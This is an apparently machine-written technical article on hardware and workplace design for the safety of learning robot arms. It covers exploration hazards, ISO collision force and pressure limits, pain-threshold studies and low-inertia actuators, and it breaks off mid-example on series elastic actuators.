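# Hardware and environment design for the safety of learning robots

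## Learning robots, their hazards and the order of protective measures

A learning robot is a robot whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data or experience, and may keep changing in use. Its engineers write a training procedure, which produces a policy. The policy is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into commands. Because nobody writes this rule line by line, nobody can work out in advance everything the robot will do.

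Engineers use algorithmic and physical safeguards to keep an unexpected command from doing harm. Algorithmic safeguards are part of the training method or of software that checks or changes the policy's commands. Physical safeguards are part of the robot's body, its surroundings, or stop circuits separate from the policy. Examples include a light arm, a soft wrist, a fence, and a bench with nothing breakable on it. Machine builders relied on physical safeguards long before robots could learn, and the subject's vocabulary comes largely from their work.

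### How a robot learns, and why its commands can surprise

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. It tries an action, a reward signal scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make rewarded actions more likely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to teach a Franka arm, a common research robot, to push a plug into a socket. At each step, the policy took in images from two wrist cameras and the arm's own readings of position, speed and force. It then output six numbers specifying a small shift and a small rotation of the gripper. The reward recorded only success or failure. After eight minutes of training, the arm seated the plug in all 50 attempts, though the researchers did not vary the scene between attempts.

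A learning robot explores by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, and early in training its choices can be almost random. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a page of documentation for teaching code that runs on simulated tasks, describes a common way to begin: for the first 10,000 steps, by default, the code draws each action from "a uniform random distribution over valid actions". "Valid" means only that the interface accepts the command, so a lunge at the table is as likely as a gentle approach to the socket. On a real arm receiving ten commands a second, this phase would last nearly seventeen minutes. Researchers who train real arms often start from demonstrations instead, which shortens this phase, but some randomness remains as long as the robot explores. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the developers of a method for safer exploration, warns that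 such randomness can make a robot exceed limits it must never cross.

Faulty learning also produces odd commands, even when no part of the robot is broken. Liu and colleagues studied when a human supervisor has to step in during training. Sometimes the policy wrongly estimated future reward and kept steering the arm away from the socket. At other times the arm oscillated around one spot or jammed near the target.

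Imitation learning avoids most of the random trying. People or a hand-written program supply recorded examples of the task, and training fits the policy to reproduce the recorded action for each situation. The policy is less reliable in situations the examples left out. In the plug-insertion experiment of *Tactile Beyond Pixels* (2025), the socket stayed in one place and the arm started somewhere within a space of 5 by 5 by 2 centimetres. A hand resting on the power strip would be a new situation for a policy trained like that. The network would still output a series of gripper positions, but its training does not ensure that they would be sensible. Small errors also add up, each carrying the arm a little further from the recorded paths. Researchers therefore often add corrective examples. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*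 (2026) supplements 100 example trajectories per task with 50 corrective ones. These corrections widen the range of situations the examples cover, but still leave some out.

Exploring only in simulation, where a crash does no damage, now works well for some tasks. A policy in *InsertAnything* (2026), trained only on a simulated six-sided peg, succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that were new to it. But the finished policy can still fail in the real world, as this one did in 5% of attempts. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats safe exploration and safe execution as separate problems, with safe execution hardest when conditions in use differ from those in training.

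It is prudent to assume that a policy may at some point issue any command its interface allows. A narrow interface gives only limited protection, because small commands can add up. Suppose each command can move the gripper's target by at most one centimetre, and the controller beneath the policy pulls the gripper towards that target like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. With the gripper at the table's surface, five downward commands in a row put the target five centimetres below it. The table blocks the gripper, and the arm presses down with 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram mass.

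### Hazard, risk and three kinds of harm

The general standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity. A heavy arm swinging across an empty, locked room is a serious hazard but poses little risk to people.

In a draft revision of the standard, ISO (2025) splits the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, such as a sudden swing, and the person's chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Exposure covers how many people come within reach of the hazard, how often and for how long. Learning can worsen all three parts. Exploration makes sudden swings more frequent. Training takes many attempts, and if a person must put the plug back after each one (a reset), exposure rises with the number of attempts. Harm is also harder to avoid,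 because an exploring robot has no fixed cycle that a worker could learn in order to keep clear, as a conventional robot does.

ISO also warns designers not to treat a clean accident record as proof of low risk. This warning is especially relevant to learning robots, because the record may come from a policy the robot no longer uses. The draft partly recognises the problem by listing "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" among the causes of malfunction, along with broken components and power disturbances. Its wording is not yet final; according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a third draft went to a twelve-week ballot on 20 July 2026.

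ISO defines "harm" as injury or damage to human health, which excludes damage to property and the environment. Learning robots need a broader definition, because trial and error can also damage the robot and its surroundings. It is useful to distinguish harm to people, to the robot and to its surroundings, because a measure that reduces one may have no effect on another or make it worse. For example, a fence protects the technician but not the socket inside it. A thick steel housing helps the arm survive its own collisions, but makes it heavier and harder, and so more dangerous to anyone it hits.

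### The order of protective measures

Workplace safety ranks measures by how reliably they work. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, gives five levels, from most to least effective:

1. **Elimination** removes the hazard altogether.
2. **Substitution** replaces its source with something safer, for instance a heavy arm with a light one.
3. **Engineering controls** keep the hazard from reaching people, with barriers or changes to the equipment.
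4. **Administrative controls** change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter.
5. **Personal protective equipment** is worn by the worker: gloves, safety glasses, a hard hat.

CDC addresses employers, who often have to use machines they did not design, while the three-step method of ISO 12100 is for designers. The first step is inherently safe design, which removes or reduces hazards through the machine itself, for example by limiting its force or the mass and speed of its moving parts. The second is to add guards and protective devices for hazards that design cannot deal with. The last is to give users information about the remaining risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires machinery manufacturers to apply the same steps "in the order given".

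The two schemes do not match exactly. A redesigned gripper could count as an engineering control for CDC and as inherently safe design for ISO. Both prefer measures that do not depend on anyone's behaviour. CDC ranks its top three levels higher because they work "without significant human interaction", whereas rules and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. ISO adds that "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated", and that people may not follow instructions. It also tells designers to consider why users might bypass a guard, for example because it slows production. Human supervision of training has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues note that the people who watch a robot and take over when it goes wrong get tired and vary in how quickly they respond.

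With a learning robot, safety can also depend on how the policy behaves. The standards do not rank algorithmic safeguards in quite these terms, but the same reasoning applies. A protection that works only while the policy behaves as it did in testing can fail when the policy does something unexpected. The analogy with human behaviour has limits, since software does not get tired or take shortcuts to meet a quota. Some physical safeguards also depend on people, such as an emergency stop button, which somebody has to press.

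### Limiting the worst case and changing the odds

A physical safeguard lowers the maximum harm that any command accepted by the interface could do in a given situation. This limit holds for every policy, including those that later training will produce. An algorithmic safeguard typically leaves the maximum unchanged and makes the policy less likely to choose the commands that cause it.

Unlikely events matter because robots attempt the same task many times. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a damaging push, the chance of at least one such push in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

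*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) describes a simulated experiment that used both sorts of protection. A policy pushed a peg into a hole at an angle, under two requirements. The first was a permitted range for the controller's gain, which sets how hard the arm pushes back for a given error in position. The policy could request any gain, but a separate layer of software moved each request into the permitted range, so the applied gain could never leave it. The second was a limit on the pushing force, which the policy received as an input and was trained to stay below. Across five training runs, the policy completed the insertion within the force limit in 85.8% of attempts on average, far more than the 50.1% for a controller with one fixed gain, but training did not guarantee this result on every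 attempt.

Both protections were software, so dividing protections into physical and algorithmic does not quite divide them into certain and probable. Software outside the policy can impose a hard limit on a number that it sets directly. Force is harder to limit because it also depends on friction, alignment and the stiffness of whatever the robot touches. The Robohub article reports a similar gap in its own method, which confines the robot to commands that respect its constraints. Small violations remain because a digital controller acts in discrete steps, and the method cannot guarantee long-term safety when other things in the scene move by themselves.

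A physical limit directly restricts the force a robot can exert. For example, if a single hinged link is half a metre long and its joint can produce at most 20 newton-metres of torque, its tip can push steadily at right angles to the link with no more than 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 newtons, whatever the policy commands. The limit applies only to steady pushing, because the force of a blow also depends on mass and speed. A link too weak to do damage may also be unable to do its job.

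### A plug and a socket

In this example, a small arm on a bench learns to plug in a power lead, the task used in *Event2Reward* (2026). The plug starts in the gripper, and the arm must line it up with the socket and push until it is fully seated. A technician occasionally comes over to straighten the socket or free a jammed plug. The table lists the main hazards in the order of the three-step method, with the best available measure for each and what is left for a warning to cover.

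| Hazard | Who or what suffers | Best measure available | Left for a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live contacts in the socket | People, robot | **Removed:** train on a socket with no supply | Test before anyone connects the supply |
| Arm hits itself | Robot | **Removed** for most poses: joint stops keep the links apart | Loose cables and added tools |
| Gripper strikes a hand | People | **Shrunk** by a light, slow arm, then **fenced off** | Reaching in during maintenance |
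| Plug traps a finger against the socket | People | **Shrunk** by a force limit, then **fenced off** | Clearing a jam by hand |
| Socket breaks | Surroundings | **Shrunk:** a mounting that gives way under load | Hidden cracks, found by inspection |
| Motor overheats | Robot | **Shrunk:** a stronger motor, backed by a thermal cut-out | Casing still hot after a stop |

The motor is the least obvious entry. When the plug jams, the arm stops moving but the motor keeps drawing current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of that current. An exploring policy may keep pushing for a long time because it has not yet learned to stop.

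A guard with a door that stops the motors when opened would keep hands out while the arm runs, but somebody will eventually have to go inside. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator, cites a 1984 case in which a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance. The robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole, which was presumably there to protect people but left the worker no room to move away.

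A crushed finger is the hardest injury to prevent. ISO's usual remedy for a crushing gap is to make it wide enough for the body part to enter safely or too narrow for it to enter. This works between the links of the arm but not between plug and socket, because the task is to close that gap. A force limit alone is not enough either, because it must let the arm push hard enough to seat the plug, and a finger caught in the gap would be pushed just as hard.

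## How mass, speed and softness decide whether a collision hurts

A robot arm whose motors can push steadily with only 40 newtons can still strike with several hundred, because a collision transfers much of the moving arm's kinetic energy within hundredths of a second. Some of that energy sets the struck hand or forearm in motion, and some compresses the flesh, which causes the pain.

Engineers usually estimate the force of a collision by treating the robot and person as two masses with a spring between them. ISO uses this model in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One mode it describes, power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the model step by step and examine its assumptions.

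### Two masses and a spring

The model uses effective masses. An effective mass is how much mass the robot or body part acts as if it has at the point and in the direction of the collision, which can differ a good deal from its actual mass. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 gives it an effective mass of 2 kg because a blow to the forearm also moves part of the upper arm and shoulder. It gives the thigh of a standing person 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it away.

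Suppose a robot of effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body part of effective mass m_H. The flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k.

1. **Momentum.** As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. At greatest compression both move at the same speed, v* = m_R·v/(m_R + m_H).
2. **Energy.** The robot began with kinetic energy ½·m_R·v². At greatest compression the two masses together have ½·(m_R + m_H)·v*². The difference has gone into the spring. It comes to ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H).
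3. **Force.** A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k). Setting this equal to ½·μ·v² gives the peak force, F = v·√(k·μ).
4. **Speed limit.** If the body part can tolerate a force F_max, the robot may arrive no faster than v_max = F_max/√(k·μ).

Speed matters most in this formula. Halving it halves the force, whereas a designer who wanted the same gain from softness would have to cut the stiffness to a quarter. (Zanella and colleagues write at one point that the permitted speed varies inversely with stiffness, but their formula gives the square root.)

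The reduced mass μ is always smaller than either of the two masses. If the robot is much heavier than the body part, μ is close to m_H, and making the robot heavier still hardly changes the force. A body part trapped against a table or a wall behaves like an infinitely heavy mass, so μ equals m_R and all the robot's kinetic energy goes into the flesh. This is the mechanical difference between clamped contact and transient contact, a brief impact in which the body part is free to recoil.

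*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that the specification's speed limits are too strict because they assume a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that the force peaks at greatest compression, before any rebound begins, so it makes no difference whether the bodies bounce afterwards. The reply is convincing about peak force, but flesh is still not a perfect spring. Measurements described below show that it stiffens as it compresses.

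### Where the limits come from

For each region of the body, ISO/TS 15066 lists a maximum force and a maximum pressure. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), prints the table with notes on its origin. The pressure limits come from the pain thresholds of 100 adults at 29 body sites. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured these by pressing a small probe against each volunteer until the feeling of pressure turned into pain. The force limits, which writers on the subject often trace to the same study, come from a separate review of 180 published sources. They mark the onset of injuries too slight to reach grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a scoring system from accident medicine.

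The pressure limit for each site is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached it.

The Mainz tests applied pressure slowly. For brief impacts, which Zanella and colleagues describe as lasting under half a second, the table doubles the force and pressure limits, except on the skull, forehead and face. The doubling is based on older experiments in which people tolerated at least twice as much load when it was brief. DGUV considers a factor of two cautious because the experiments usually found a higher factor.

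### A forearm, free and trapped

The table allows 160 newtons on a forearm for sustained contact, and therefore 320 for a brief impact. DGUV gives the forearm a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, or 40,000 newtons per metre. If a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg hits a free forearm of 2 kg, the reduced mass is 15 × 2/17 = 1.76 kg. The robot's speed limit is then 320/√(40,000 × 1.76), or about 1.2 metres per second. The table below repeats the calculation for a lighter robot, a clamped forearm and a standing person's thigh, which has a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre.

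| Body part | Force limit | Speed limit, 15 kg robot | Speed limit, 3 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm, free to recoil | 320 N | 1.20 m/s | 1.46 m/s |
| Forearm, clamped | 160 N | 0.21 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| Thigh, person standing | 440 N | 0.56 m/s | 1.16 m/s |

Cutting the robot's mass to a fifth raises the speed limit for a free forearm by only 21%, because the forearm is so light that either robot pushes it aside. For the clamped forearm and the thigh, the same cut more than doubles the permitted speed. A light robot therefore helps most when the body part it hits is trapped or heavy.

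The figures for the clamped forearm follow Zanella and colleagues, who apply the sustained limit to the whole collision. DGUV's more lenient test rules allow a short peak at the start of clamping, up to the limit for brief impacts, if the steady force that follows stays below the sustained limit. Applying those rules would double the two speeds for clamping, but the robot would have to stop pushing soon after contact, which an exploring policy may not do by itself.

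ISO/TS 15066 gives less protection against clamping than it appears to, because it lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but still calculates the speed limit with the formula for one that can recoil. For the 15 kg robot, that speed limit is 0.60 metres per second. At that speed, hitting a forearm pinned to the bench would produce a peak force of 466 newtons, nearly three times the force limit. Zanella and colleagues recommend the clamped formula wherever trapping is possible. That includes most work at a bench, where a hand may lie between the gripper and the tabletop.

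### How much mass a robot presents

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the total mass of its moving parts, plus the load it carries. For an unloaded Franka arm, the type used in the plug experiment described earlier, the estimate is about 5.5 kg in every pose and direction.

The real effective mass depends on both. For a uniform 3 kg rod hinged at one end, the effective mass for a sideways push at the tip is only 1 kg, a third of the rod's mass, because the parts near the hinge barely move. ISO's rule would give 1.5 kg. A push along the rod towards the hinge acts against the bearing and whatever it is bolted to, so the effective mass is practically unlimited.

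For an arm with several joints, the general formula is

m_u = 1/(uᵀ·J·M⁻¹·Jᵀ·u)

Here u is the direction of the collision, M describes the inertia at the joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Read from right to left, the expression in brackets gives the torque that a force of one newton along u puts on each joint, then the resulting acceleration of the joints, and finally the acceleration of the contact point along u. Dividing the force by this acceleration gives a mass. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) used a formula of this kind to explain why two commercial arms struck with different forces at different heights and distances from their bases.

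Zanella and colleagues compared the two estimates on a computer model of the Franka arm, sampling positions 5 centimetres apart and 20 collision directions at each. With the detailed formula, the permitted speed towards a free forearm averaged 1.69 metres per second. ISO's rule allowed 78% of that, and for a thigh only 56%. The simple rule therefore usually makes the robot much slower than it needs to be, but it allows the robot to move too fast in any pose where the true mass is higher than the estimate. An exploring policy may end up in any pose the joints permit, including these, so it is safer to assume the largest effective mass in the permitted workspace or to adjust the speed limit continuously. Continuous adjustment needs an accurate model of the arm and its load, and some idea of where a person might be.

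### Edges and tools

Pressure is force divided by area, so the same push can be harmless or injurious depending on the area of contact. The limit for sustained pressure on the forearm muscle is 180 newtons per square centimetre. If the gripper holds a plug with a flat pin whose end measures 2 by 5 millimetres, or 0.1 square centimetres, the pin may press on the forearm with only 18 newtons. The arm from the opening of this section, with its maximum push of 40 newtons, would produce 400 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the limit. With a knife edge, the same push would produce thousands of newtons per square centimetre.

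An otherwise gentle arm can therefore injure someone when it holds a sharp tool. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots told a safety conference that a robot too weak to hurt anyone still needs a guard if its job is to handle a knife (Control Design, *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, 2016). With a learning robot, the designers may not know in advance what the gripper will hold, since a policy trained to clear a bench can pick up a screwdriver as well as a sponge.

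DGUV requires a robot to meet both a pressure limit and a force limit, so enlarging the contact area helps only while pressure is the tighter of the two. Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the area lets the robot move twice as fast, which is true only under that condition. On the forearm muscle, the force limit of 160 newtons becomes the tighter one once the contact area exceeds about 0.9 square centimetres, and beyond that a larger or softer surface no longer raises the permitted force. The separate force limit exists because a broad, padded blow may put little pressure on the skin and still overload the tissue underneath, or knock someone over. Pressure also concentrates at edges, so a flat tool with square corners is worse than you would expect from its total area.

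Because so much depends on shape, DGUV tells installers to measure the finished system by running it into a spring-mounted sensor covered with a pressure-sensitive film. A limit on force or speed counts in the measurement only if it is a safety function, meaning that its reliability meets a functional safety standard. The tester must switch off every other limit, including a policy's learned tendency to move slowly near people, or assume the worst case.

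### Crash tests and the Head Injury Criterion

Early researchers on robot collisions borrowed their measures of harm from the car industry. The best known is the Head Injury Criterion, which scores a blow by the head's acceleration. If that acceleration averages ā, in multiples of gravity, over a period of t seconds, the score for that period is t × ā^2.5. The blow's overall score is the highest for any period up to a set length, usually 15 or 36 milliseconds.

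Because of the exponent, a short, violent blow scores higher than a long, mild one that changes the head's speed by the same amount. An average of 50 g for 10 milliseconds scores 0.01 × 50^2.5, or about 177, while 100 g for 5 milliseconds scores 500.

In the 2000s, Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) drove robot arms into crash-test dummies and scored the blows in this way. The scores were low at speeds up to about 2 metres per second, even for heavy robots, as long as the head was free to move. The two-mass model explains why the robot's weight made so little difference. The head's peak acceleration is the peak force divided by the head's mass. As the robot gets heavier, this acceleration approaches v·√(k/m_H), which does not depend on the robot's mass.

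A low score means that a serious head injury from acceleration is unlikely, but it does not rule out cuts, broken teeth or pain. The score also does not account for clamping. If a robot arm crushes a head against a wall, the score stays near zero because the head hardly accelerates. The criterion remains useful for faster objects that hit and bounce away. *Assessing transferred energy in drone impacts using rigid impactor tests*, for example, uses it to estimate the chance of skull fracture and brain injury.

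ISO/TS 15066 limits force and pressure instead, and its limits are strictest for the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Franka arm may approach a face at only 0.22 metres per second on average, even when the head can recoil. If the robot cannot determine which part of the body it might hit, it has to observe the face limit everywhere. Under ISO's rule for robot mass, that limit is 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. DGUV advises installers to lay out the workplace so that the head stays out of the robot's range.

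### What volunteers felt

When ISO published its force limits, most of them had not been tested on people. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested 112 volunteers at 28 body sites. To imitate clamping, an operator used a crank to press a probe into the skin until the volunteer felt slight pain and released the pressure with a switch. To imitate impacts, they used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, which struck the same spot repeatedly, at most sites 0.05 metres per second faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles beforehand.

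Tests with a blunt, foam-covered probe gave force limits for the forearm muscle of 100 newtons for clamping and 170 for impact, compared with 160 and 320 in ISO/TS 15066. The new limits are lower partly because they are based on pain, while the older ones are based on slight injury. The ratio of the impact limit to the clamping limit is a fairer comparison. For blunt contact, it averaged 1.8 across the body but ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so a uniform factor of two is about right on average but sets the impact limit too high at some sites.

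Behrens and colleagues strapped each limb in place, but Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, left it free to recoil, as it would be in most accidental bumps. They swung a pendulum of about 13 kg at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men, raising the speed from 0.8 metres per second to at most 2. They struck each man with an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 40 millimetres and with a wedge whose edge had a radius of 5 millimetres. The force took about 30 to 40 milliseconds to peak, which leaves a robot little time to detect the contact and stop. Two volunteers had reddened skin afterwards, and none had bruises.

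| Impact limit | Upper arm | Thigh |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 | 300 N | 440 N |
| Han and colleagues, cylinder | 272 N | 311 N |
| Han and colleagues, wedge | 168 N | 255 N |
| Behrens and colleagues, foam disc | 115 N | 204 N |

The large difference between the two studies' results is hard to explain because the studies differed in several ways at once: strapped or free limbs, foam or metal, and mixed-sex groups or men only. The second study allows a cleaner comparison between shapes, because the same pendulum hit the same men on the same arm. They tolerated about 60% more force from the cylinder than from the wedge.

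New force limits also need new stiffness values. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, used the pendulum data to plot force against the depth of the dent in the skin. The forearm muscle was soft at first, then stiffened to about 21 newtons per millimetre, roughly half the value in ISO/TS 15066, which nobody had verified by experiment. Softer flesh permits a higher speed, which partly offsets the lower force limit. With both new values, the formula gives 0.89 metres per second for the 15 kg robot against a free forearm and 1.07 for the 3 kg robot, both about a quarter less than before. Combining the new force limit with the old stiffness would give the heavier robot only 0.64.

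The pressure limits did come from tests on people, but a repeat of those tests gave much lower values. Behrens and colleagues followed the Mainz procedure with a control group of eleven, using an identical metal block of 14 by 14 millimetres. The Mainz values were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz researchers had reported 335 newtons per square centimetre, while the control group gave 49. Behrens and colleagues point out that the Mainz pressure should correspond to a force of roughly 335 newtons, but the Mainz researchers had recorded only 36. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men and got results much closer to the lower figures. The question remains open because the control group was small and its peak pressures include estimates for the block's rounded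 edges, which the sensor film did not cover. Behrens and colleagues nevertheless propose lowering the limit for sustained pressure on the forearm muscle from 180 newtons per square centimetre to 50. The plug pin would then be allowed 5 newtons, far too little for most plugs.

The force needed to cause pain may not scale with contact area as the formula suggests. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square blocks with sides of 7, 14 and 24 millimetres against six places on the arms and hands of eleven men. At every site, the middle block needed the most force to cause pain, whereas the largest should have needed the most if pain depended on pressure alone. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the small block, 64 with the middle one and 32 with the large one. Numbing the skin with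 an anaesthetic cream raised the thresholds for the small and large blocks but not for the middle one, which suggests that different nerves respond to different sizes. The operator raised the force by hand and knew which block was in use, so the result needs repeating. Until then, it is risky to scale a limit measured with one shape to another by area.

### Pain or injury, and whose

Limits based on pain make robots slow. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling takes about three times the force that first causes pain, and they call for a debate on whether standards should permit more than the onset of pain. People can also bear much more force than it takes to cause pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, which covers 40 men and 29 body sites, average pain onset ranged from 24 to 107 newtons depending on the site, and the most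 the men would bear ranged from 90 to 430 newtons.

One practical reason to keep pain as the criterion is that researchers can measure it on living volunteers without harming them. Data on injury come mainly from corpses, dummies and reconstructed accidents, from which researchers can learn little about mild injuries in living people, as Zanella and colleagues note. Researchers also use animal tissue as a substitute. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes experiments in which a pendulum representing the robot strikes pig tissue mounted on a second pendulum that recoils like a human hand or arm. Since pain normally comes before injury, a robot that stays below the pain threshold should also stay below the injury threshold, even if the exact injury threshold is unknown.

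The permitted severity of a collision should also depend on how often contact happens. A worker might accept a bruise from a fault that occurs once in ten years, but not from an exploring arm that bumps into people every day. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* allows for this by basing the permitted severity on either pain or slight injury, depending on the collision risk in the workplace. However, all these limits apply to a single contact. Zanella and colleagues observe that existing standards do not address the strain from repeated or prolonged contact.

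The volunteers were also a narrow group. Han and colleagues tested only men aged 19 to 32, and the pressure studies by Park and by Lucas also used only men. Behrens and colleagues included women but proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. Their statistical model puts the limit for sustained force on the upper arm at about 75 newtons for a group of women and 111 for a group of men, and they propose 100 for everyone. In *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings*, a 2025 review of fifteen years of research, Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues list this lack of variety among the field's persistent problems.

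It is reasonable to treat the gap between pain and injury as a safety margin for healthy adults of working age, the only people these studies examined. A woman with a low threshold may feel pain at 100 newtons, but she is unlikely to be injured. The assumption is much less reasonable for children or frail older people, whose skin and bones may tolerate less force. DGUV's 2017 guidance excludes household robots, so a designer who wants a robot to learn in someone's home cannot simply use the forearm limit from the factory table.

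## Robot arms and bodies that carry little energy

The rotor, the spinning part of a motor, can add more to an arm's effective mass than all the arm's metal, even if the rotor weighs only a few hundred grams. This is because of the gears between the motor and the joint. Most arms have them because electric motors work best turning fast with little torque, while a robot's joint has to turn slowly with a lot of it. With a ratio of 100:1, the rotor turns a hundred times for each turn of the joint, and the gears multiply the motor's torque by nearly a hundred.

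### How gears multiply a motor's inertia

With a gear ratio of N, the rotor turns at N times the joint's speed ω. If the rotor's moment of inertia is J, its kinetic energy is ½·J·(N·ω)². A part with inertia N²·J would have the same energy at the joint's speed, and engineers call N²·J the reflected inertia. At the end of an arm of length L, it adds an effective mass of N²·J/L².

Suppose a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² drives an arm half a metre long. With 100:1 gears, its reflected inertia is 100² × 0.0001 = 1 kg·m², equivalent to a mass of 1/0.5² = 4 kg at the arm's tip. With 10:1 gears, the equivalent mass is 0.04 kg.

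The ratio is squared because the gears weaken an outside push twice. One newton at the tip puts 0.5 newton-metres on the joint, but 100:1 gears pass only 0.005 newton-metres to the rotor. The rotor accelerates at 50 radians per second squared, which the gears reduce to 0.5 at the joint. The tip therefore accelerates at 0.25 metres per second squared, as a 4 kg mass would under the same force.

ISO's rule of thumb estimates effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts, which leaves out almost all of this. A solid rotor with this inertia and a radius of 3 centimetres weighs about 220 grams, so it adds only 110 grams to the estimate. The detailed formula gives the right answer only if the engineer adds the reflected inertia to the joint inertias in M.

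Comparing the two gear ratios with the same rotor overstates the advantage of the low ratio, because the 10:1 arm has only a tenth of the strength. To push with 40 newtons at the tip, its motor must produce 2 newton-metres instead of 0.2. A motor of the same radius but ten times the length could do that, and its rotor, with ten times the inertia, would add 0.4 kg at the tip. That is still a tenth of the original 4 kg, but the motor would weigh about ten times as much. A wider motor would save weight because torque grows roughly with the square of the radius, but the inertia of a ring-shaped rotor grows with the cube. Making the radius 3.2 times as large would give ten times the torque for about 3.2 times the weight, and the rotor would add about 1.3 kg at the tip.

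### Light links and backdrivable motors

A motor's position matters as well as its gearing. A mass m at distance r from the joint of an arm of length L adds m·(r/L)² to the effective mass at the tip. A 600-gram motor placed 40 centimetres along the half-metre arm adds 0.38 kg, but only 6 grams if it is moved to 5 centimetres from the joint. Belts or cables can then drive the distant joints, and the arm has less moving mass to stop in a collision. *Preliminary Design of a Whole-Arm Manipulation System* (Salisbury, Townsend and colleagues, 1988) describes an early arm of this kind. Moving the motor does not change its reflected inertia, though, because the gears multiply the rotor's inertia by the same factor wherever the motor sits.

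Low gear ratios reduce reflected inertia. When an arm with 10:1 gears hits something, the contact force easily turns the motor backwards, so engineers call the joint backdrivable. Friction is also lower, because gears multiply the rotor's friction by the gear ratio. Overcoming a drag of 0.01 newton-metres at the rotor takes 2 newtons at the tip with 100:1 gears and 0.2 newtons with 10:1 gears. With so little friction, the controller can estimate the contact force from the motor current, without a separate force sensor. *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah* (Wensing, Wang and colleagues, 2017) analyses a running robot whose legs have gears of about 6:1, which let the motors give way each time a foot strikes the ground.

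Builders of learning robots have adopted the same idea for arms. *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (Gealy, McKinley and colleagues, 2019) presented Blue, an arm for collecting training demonstrations. Blue can carry 2 kg and repeats positions to within 4 millimetres, whereas the Franka arm repeats them to within about a tenth of a millimetre. OpenArm, an open-source arm that the company Enactic released in 2025 for research on learning, also has backdrivable motors.

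An arm that replays a stored path would fail to insert a plug into a socket if it were off by 4 millimetres. The same error matters less when a learned policy uses images from a wrist camera to correct the arm as it approaches. Learning therefore makes low-precision arms more useful, although the policy cannot correct errors that are not visible in the images, for instance when the gripper hides the socket.

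Low gear ratios also make the motor heat up more when the arm jams. To hold the same force against a stuck plug, the original motor behind 10:1 gears would need ten times the current, and its windings would give off a hundred times the heat. The motor that is ten times as long spreads the load but still gives off ten times the heat. A backdrivable arm can also fall when it loses power, because gravity can move its joints as easily as a person can. A brake on each joint prevents this, but it also stops a person from pushing the arm off a trapped finger.

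### A spring between the motor and the link

A designer can instead keep the high gear ratio and put a spring between the gears and the link. Pratt and Williamson proposed this in *Series Elastic Actuators* (1995), when engineers usually made that connection as stiff as possible. A sensor measures how far the spring bends, which shows the force on the link, and the controller runs the motor to adjust that force.

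Suppose the half-metre link is a uniform 3 kg rod, which has an effective mass of 1 kg at the tip. Its motor and 100:1 gears add 4 kg to that effective mass. A spring of 100 newton-metres per radian in the joint gives the tip a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre, a hundredth of a forearm's. The tip hits a forearm at 1 metre per second.

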